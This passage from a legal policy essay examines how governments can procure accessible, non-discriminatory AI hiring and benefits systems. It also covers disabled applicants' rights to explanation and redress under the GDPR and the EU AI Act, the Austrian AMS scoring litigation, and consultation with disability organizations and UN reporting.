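A public agency can ask for all this before it signs a contract. Quinn argues in paragraph 57 that the Convention already requires governments to buy AI that is accessible and does not discriminate. Recommendation (f) applies the same condition to the state's "extensions", which presumably include a private firm that runs a public job centre. It requires the systems to be "human rights-compliant". Any supplier can claim this, so the agency has to turn the phrase into requirements it can check.

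A city buying an online aptitude test for office staff should begin its specification with what applicants must be able to do. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/882* (2019), one of the two directives behind article 16(l), lists performance criteria, including use without vision, without hearing, with limited strength and with limited cognition. The European standard EN 301 549, which standards bodies originally wrote for public purchasing, gives detailed technical requirements for the accessibility of websites, software and equipment. A buyer can use it to check whether a blind applicant can operate the test, but it does not cover whether the test scores that applicant fairly.

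Canada's standard on accessible and equitable AI, CAN-ASC-6.2:2025, covers disabled people's access to AI systems, unfair treatment by those systems, and how organizations should manage them. Like other standards from Accessibility Standards Canada, it is voluntary unless a regulation or contract makes it binding, so the city could adopt parts of it in its tender. The city would still need to add its own accommodation requirements, such as a timer that staff can change for one applicant and a way to enter an interview result in place of a score.

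The city then needs evidence. The UN Human Rights Council's *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025), a report by its working group on business and human rights, describes how Chile uses standard tender terms to ask suppliers for fairness statistics and bias analyses. The working group also found that public buyers often know much less about AI than sellers do and have little time to question the sellers' claims. Requests are therefore more useful if a non-expert can judge the answers. The city could ask which screen readers the supplier tested, with how many disabled people, what went wrong and what it changed. A supplier that reports no problems probably did not test thoroughly. An impact assessment may answer some of these questions.

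Before awarding the contract, the city should pay disabled people to take the test with their own equipment. Quinn notes that companies typically develop video screening tools without disabled test subjects. Even half a dozen testers, though too few to measure a rejection rate, can find a question that no screen reader can open. They should also request an accommodation to see whether anyone receives the request. The city must be able to use the results in deciding who wins the contract.

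The contract should set deadlines for repairing accessibility faults and require new tests after major updates, because updates can break working features. It should also give the city access to the records it needs for an audit. The working group would put transparency ahead of trade secrets where the risk to human rights is high, and suppliers are easier to persuade of this before the sale. The contract should also specify who answers accommodation requests. The working group cites Spain's football league, which was fined over biometric checks in stadiums and replied that it was not responsible for processing the data. As an employer, the city cannot pass its accommodation duty to the supplier, but it can require the supplier to help within, say, two working days.

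The city should be able to end the contract if the supplier fails to repair a serious barrier on time, refuses an audit, or releases an update that removes the means of accommodation. The city also needs a way to keep hiring without the software. According to the UN Human Rights Council report, Denmark's data protection authority in 2022 suspended the use of Google laptops and software that the municipality of Helsingør had bought for its primary schools, because of an unresolved privacy risk. A buyer with no alternative will be tempted to tolerate a fault, so the city should keep some recruiters who can assess applicants themselves. Quinn's non-algorithmic route would give these recruiters regular practice.

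Strict conditions may deter suppliers, particularly where only a few firms sell a product. A small city has little influence over a large software company. A national government can help by writing common terms for all its agencies, as Chile has done, or by buying jointly with others. If no product meets every condition, the city could accept one with a plan to fix it by a set date and offer applicants a human assessment in the meantime, as long as that assessment would still be useful without the missing feature.

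The 2025 UN report goes further than Quinn on several points, including training for public buyers and a public register of AI systems, but it does not mention reasonable accommodation. A government that followed only this report could therefore buy a well-documented, publicly registered test with a timer that nobody can change.

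## Giving explanations and redress, and involving disabled people's organizations

A city that buys a hiring system can use its contract to demand records from the supplier. Applicants the system rejects have no contract with the supplier, so they depend on the law to find out what happened and get a remedy.

Suppose a woman with gaps in her work history from chronic illness applies for an office job and a public benefit. Software scores both applications, and both are rejected. To challenge the decisions, she has to find out that software was used, get the reasons, show that they amount to disability discrimination, and persuade someone with the power to change the result.

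### Learning that a system was used

The refusal letters may not mention software. To counter commercial secrecy, Quinn asks companies in paragraph 78(a) to follow open-source and open-data standards and publish information about their systems. This mostly helps researchers and disabled people's organizations. The woman cannot learn from a vendor's website that this employer used the product on her application. She needs a notice addressed to her, preferably before the decision, when she can still ask for an accommodation.

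Article 26 of the AI Act will require deployers to notify people when a high-risk system makes decisions about them or helps to make those decisions. The article does not require the notice to be in a format the person can use, so a government that wanted to follow Quinn would have to add this requirement.

The woman could also search the public database of high-risk systems that article 71 sets up. Providers register their products there and public bodies register the systems they use, so she may find the benefits agency's system and a summary of its impact assessment. Private employers do not have to register, so she might find the hiring product and still not know whether this employer had used it. Police, migration and border systems go into a section that the public cannot see.

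Few job seekers will search a database. Noori makes the more promising suggestion that disability organizations could use it to identify the systems in their country, collect accounts of those that do not work and pass these accounts to the supervisory authorities.

### Getting reasons

Next, the woman asks the employer and the agency for their reasons. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. An October 2025 decision by Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde, shows what this can involve. Someone had asked a credit agency how it calculated their scores and received some basic data but no intelligible explanation. The authority ordered the agency to explain which personal data it used, on what statistical principles, how much each item counted and how the score might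 affect future contracts. The order was not yet final when the authority published its annual report.

If the woman learned from such an answer that months out of work had lowered her score, she could point out that she had been ill. She would not need the source code, which weakens the argument that explanations give away trade secrets. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in another Austrian case about credit scores, that a company claiming secrecy must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much to disclose.

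Quinn thinks trade agreements make secrecy worse. Many protect the confidentiality of digital products sold across borders, which he thinks makes equal treatment "difficult if not impossible" to enforce. That seems too strong. One of his two examples, the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, stops governments from demanding source code as a condition of sale, but lets a regulator or court demand it for a specific investigation. The agreement therefore obstructs routine checks on imported software more than investigations of individual cases.

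As a counterweight, Quinn proposes article 30(3) of the Convention, under which intellectual property laws must not unreasonably keep disabled people from cultural materials. In paragraph 56 he only suggests that the principle extends beyond culture, but in paragraph 72 he writes that states "certainly have ample space" to apply it to AI. An article about cultural materials can hardly support that much confidence, so a government would do better to rely on the Convention's equality provisions. In paragraph 82 he asks trade organizations to consider disabled people's rights and find ways to rebalance them with intellectual property. A government can act on this by insisting on an exception for investigations in every new trade agreement.

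A more serious weakness of the GDPR right is that it may apply only to fully automated decisions. In a credit-score case that later reached Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026), the lower court held that a person could demand an explanation only of a decision that was based solely on automated processing and had a legal or similarly serious effect. Under that reading, an employer could refuse to explain a rejection by saying that a recruiter made the final choice.

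Article 86 of the AI Act closes much of this gap. It covers significant decisions made "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output, even when a person makes them, if the applicant considers that the decision harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then require the employer to explain clearly the system's role and the main elements of the decision. But the employer may understand the product poorly, and the explanation need not cover how other disabled applicants fared.

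### Proving discrimination and obtaining a remedy

For the job, EU employment law shifts the burden of proof to the employer once the woman establishes facts that suggest discrimination. But those facts are hard to get. In 2012 the Court of Justice ruled on a claim by Galina Meister, a software developer whom a German company had twice turned down. It held that she had no right to see the company's information about other candidates, but that a refusal to disclose anything could count against the employer. If the employer mentions gaps in the woman's work history but discloses nothing about the other candidates, that might therefore be enough to shift the burden.

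Her benefit claim is harder because it depends on national law. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities assessed the EU's compliance with the Convention in its *Concluding observations on the combined second and third periodic reports* (2025). The Committee objected that EU law protects disabled people from discrimination only in employment and vocational training, and regretted the European Commission's plan to withdraw a proposed directive that would have extended this protection.

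Whichever law a claimant relies on, she needs the records to exist. An Austrian case unconnected with AI supports Quinn's concern about deleted data. A woman had complained that the public employment agency was not giving her access to her data, and while the case was pending, an organization working for the agency deleted them. Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde, found that the agency had breached her right of access, but this finding could not restore the data. The AI Act will require deployers to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months. That is short for a discrimination claim, and a government could require organizations to keep all relevant records once someone complains.

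Article 77 may help her most with proof. It lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights, including equality bodies, obtain the documentation that the Act requires. If the documents are not enough, these bodies can ask the market surveillance authority to organize a technical test. A tester could run the woman's application through the system with and without the gaps and compare the scores. She cannot order such a test herself, and an equality body with few staff may decline her case.

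Under article 85, anyone, including an organization acting on its own behalf, can complain to the market surveillance authority about a breach of the Act. The authority may then make the company correct or withdraw the system. That could protect later applicants, but it would not give the woman the job or any compensation. Her complaint might also fail because the system met every requirement of the Act, even though it treated her unfairly.

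| Article of the AI Act | What it can give her | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 71, database | Names and purposes of registered systems, and which public bodies use them | Whether a private employer used one |
| 86, explanation | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | A comparison with other applicants, or a new decision |
| 77, equality bodies | Documents and perhaps a technical test, if a body takes her case | A right to make the body act |
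| 85, complaint | Possible enforcement against the company | Compensation, or a new decision |

The July 2026 amendment means these provisions have little to apply to for now. The notice and most of the documentation are not required until the high-risk duties begin in December 2027, and Noori's advice to start monitoring the database in August 2026 predates the change. The exemption for existing systems is a longer-lasting problem. If it covers the employer's hiring program, an equality body may find no documentation to request, and the woman may have no right to an explanation under article 86.

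Quinn wants companies to offer remedies outside court. The simplest would be a review by someone who has not seen the software's score, can reverse the decision and must answer while the job is still open. If the decision concerns a benefit, the agency could make interim payments during the review, since many claimants cannot wait months for money. People who use these procedures should keep their right to sue. A government can check whether the reviews work by collecting figures on how long they take and how many change the result. If a company reviews hundreds of refusals and never reverses one, its reviewers are probably approving whatever the software decided.

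### The Austrian scoring system

Quinn mentions the scoring system of Austria's public employment agency, the AMS, only briefly. According to the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), the system used ten pieces of information, including age, sex, education, care duties and health impairments, to calculate a job seeker's chance of working a certain number of days within a set period. It then put the person in a group with high, medium or low prospects. Most support was to go to the middle group, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, a news agency report.

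Quinn took the negative weighting for disability to mean less support, but that would not be true for everyone. Someone whose lower score moved them from the high group to the middle one could get more help, while someone moved from the middle group to the low one would get less. The prediction might also have been accurate, if employers do avoid hiring people with health problems. The unfairness would then lie in the agency's rule for allocating help, which would make discrimination by employers a reason to spend less on its victims. Explaining only the score would not reveal that unfairness.

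The data protection authority opened an investigation on its own initiative. In August 2020 it banned the system from the start of 2021, when advisers were due to begin using it nationwide, unless the agency had a proper legal basis by then. The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban that December. In *Heftige Kritik an der Wiedereinführung des AMS-Algorithmus*, the Austrian disability organization ÖZIV Bundesverband protested that the system would considerably worsen disabled people's position in the labour market. The data protection authority appealed, and the appeal was still undecided when Quinn wrote.

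The appeal depended on whether the agency's advisers or its software made the decision. In December 2023 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof relied on a two-week-old judgment of the EU's Court of Justice about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. Under that judgment, a score can itself be an automated decision if the person making the final decision relies on it heavily. The Austrian agency had trained its advisers to question the scores, but the court did not think the training settled the question, and sent the case back for a closer look at how the system would influence the advisers.

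On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for the agency. The court found that advisers kept full authority and could override the system, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025). PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* reports that the judges also noted that an adviser always interviewed the job seeker first. The system never came into compulsory nationwide use, so the court's finding must rest largely on how the agency intended advisers to work. Quinn warns in paragraph 26 that people nominally making a decision may accept the machine's answer uncritically. Eurofound notes that the authority could still attempt an extraordinary appeal.

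The agency's victory had no practical effect. Its head, Johannes Kopf, told the press that it would not revive the system. He said the ban had forced it to delete everything connected with the project in autumn 2020, which destroyed almost all of an investment of about €2.5 million.

The regulator did more for disabled job seekers than a complaints procedure could have, because it acted before the launch and did not need a victim to come forward. But the case was a data protection dispute between the regulator and the agency. In a legal article on the system, Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco (2025) also count transparency and procedural fairness among the rights at risk. In five years of litigation, the courts did not have to decide whether the weighting discriminated against disabled people.

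Because the system and its data have been deleted, researchers cannot rerun old cases to see who would have lost support. A regulator could prevent this by ordering the organization to keep a sealed copy for audits. The question may well come up again, since Kopf remarked that one would probably use AI today. A successor that decided who was eligible for support would probably be a high-risk system, so article 86 should entitle job seekers to an explanation even if an adviser made the final decision.

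### Consulting disabled people's organizations

The best time to object to the agency's rule for allocating help was 2016, when work on the system began. Article 4(3) of the Convention requires states to closely consult and actively involve disabled people, through their representative organizations, in laws, policies and other decisions that concern them. Quinn applies this duty to all AI policies and to the design, development and deployment of AI systems. His claim is well supported where a government writes an AI law or builds its own benefits software. It is weaker for a private company's product, because article 4(3) is addressed to states, and a company has to consult only if a government requires it to.

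Governments also have to choose whom to consult. The Committee's general comment No. 7 (2018) distinguishes organizations that disabled people lead from charities that speak on their behalf. A single organization may know little about groups such as deaf migrants or autistic children. Quinn stresses that indigenous people, migrants, women and older people with disabilities also have the right to participate, and that disabled children have a specific right to express their views. He also wants disabled experts on the teams that design and regulate AI, including specialists in algorithms and employment discrimination.

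A government should involve disability organizations while it is still deciding whether to use AI at all. If officials ask for comments after signing the contract, an organization can improve the wording of a notice but cannot stop the purchase. A meeting by itself is therefore little evidence of meaningful involvement, and the easiest thing to check is when it took place.

Access to documents matters almost as much. To judge a benefits system, an organization needs the draft impact assessment, the test results and the rule that turns a score into a decision, in accessible formats and with enough time to read them. A confidentiality agreement can protect real trade secrets, as long as it does not stop the organization from reporting discrimination to a regulator. The Committee found in 2025 that disability organizations in the EU did not get information in time to take part effectively in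 monitoring the Convention.

The government should also pay for the organization's time, for interpreters and for independent technical advice. Funding can compromise independence, so an organization should not have to fear losing its grant after a critical report. The Committee worried that recent EU guidance on funding might restrict disability organizations' advocacy, and asked for enough financial support to protect their independence.

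After the consultation, officials should publish each recommendation with their answer, their reasons and the name of whoever decided. The duty to consult requires the government to consider disabled people's views seriously, though it does not give them a veto. Without a public record, outsiders cannot tell whether the government did so. If officials reject every recommendation that would cost money or delay the launch, the consultation was probably a formality.

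Few organizations could do this work without help, so in recommendation (g) Quinn asks states to support them in monitoring AI, dealing with companies and exposing harmful uses. According to Noori's guide, grants from the European AI & Society Fund, a philanthropic fund, made the European Disability Forum's work on AI possible. If Europe's main umbrella organization depends on such grants, small national groups are unlikely to employ anyone who can audit an algorithm. A government could pay for legal advice and, for at least five years, a technical team that several organizations share. One test of success is whether the organizations can find a fault that the government's own experts missed.

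A capable disabled people's organization can challenge a government's algorithms in court. According to Privacy International's *UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities*, one in the UK brought a case over the algorithms that the Department for Work and Pensions used on benefit claimants. In January 2024 the department admitted to Parliament that its systems "do have biases in" them, and argued that it could not catch fraudsters otherwise. The admission gives claimants good reason to ask whom the systems single out, but it does not prove bias against disabled people, since any fraud filter singles out some claims.

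### Reporting to the UN

Privacy International, a campaign group, sent this evidence to the Committee, which was following up an earlier inquiry into the UK. The Committee asked the government how it ensured that its AI tools had no inherent biases. Its report expressed concern about a bill that would let AI make social security decisions, subject to some safeguards, and called for protection against encoded bias. The bill lapsed with the 2024 election, but Parliament made a similar change in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, with tighter limits on decisions that rely on health data. The Committee could not prevent this, but it made the government answer questions in public.

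In recommendation (h), Quinn asks states to consider covering AI in their reports to UN treaty bodies, in the universal periodic review (in which governments examine each other's human rights records) and in voluntary reports on the Sustainable Development Goals. He wants them to include obstacles as well as progress. A useful report would list the systems that affect disabled people and give figures for complaints, reversed decisions and withdrawn systems. If a government described only its helpful apps, the Committee would learn nothing about discrimination.

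The Committee's 2025 findings on the EU discuss AI only briefly. The Committee was concerned that the AI Act allows AI to make decisions in education despite the risk of discrimination, and asked the EU to ensure that such systems do not discriminate. It also wanted disabled people to get clear information about their data rights and to be able to keep using assistive technology even if they refuse to share data. The sections on employment and social protection do not mention AI, although Quinn's main examples come from those fields.

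The Convention's Optional Protocol also lets individuals complain to the Committee once they have exhausted the remedies in their own country. By March 2026, 108 states had joined it, but the EU had not. The woman could use it if her country had joined, but the Committee's views do not bind governments.

The UN Human Rights Council's *The rights of persons with disabilities* (2026), adopted on 30 March 2026 as resolution 61/9, addresses AI as part of a wider subject, which its full title gives as "disability-inclusive digital technologies and infrastructure, including transport and housing". The preamble recognizes that AI can support disabled people but can also exclude them, discriminate against them and violate their privacy. The resolution encourages appropriate measures, such as having independent bodies oversee digital government, including its use of AI. Such a body could examine the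 woman's benefit refusal but not her job application. The resolution also encourages businesses to assess their effects on human rights with the active involvement of disabled people's organizations. Its passages on AI do not offer individuals an explanation or a remedy. The Council expressed appreciation for four reports by the Special Rapporteur, all later than Quinn's.

In paragraph 81, Quinn asked the Committee to consider a general comment on what the Convention requires of governments that use or regulate AI. The Committee does not appear to have started one. The general comments it reportedly adopted in August 2026 include two on situations of risk, such as wars and disasters. A general comment on AI could settle whether governments must make companies test their systems before use, and whether the right to equal treatment includes a right to an explanation. Its influence on EU law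 would be uncertain, because in 2025 the Committee still could not tell whether the EU accepted the Committee's general comments as authoritative.
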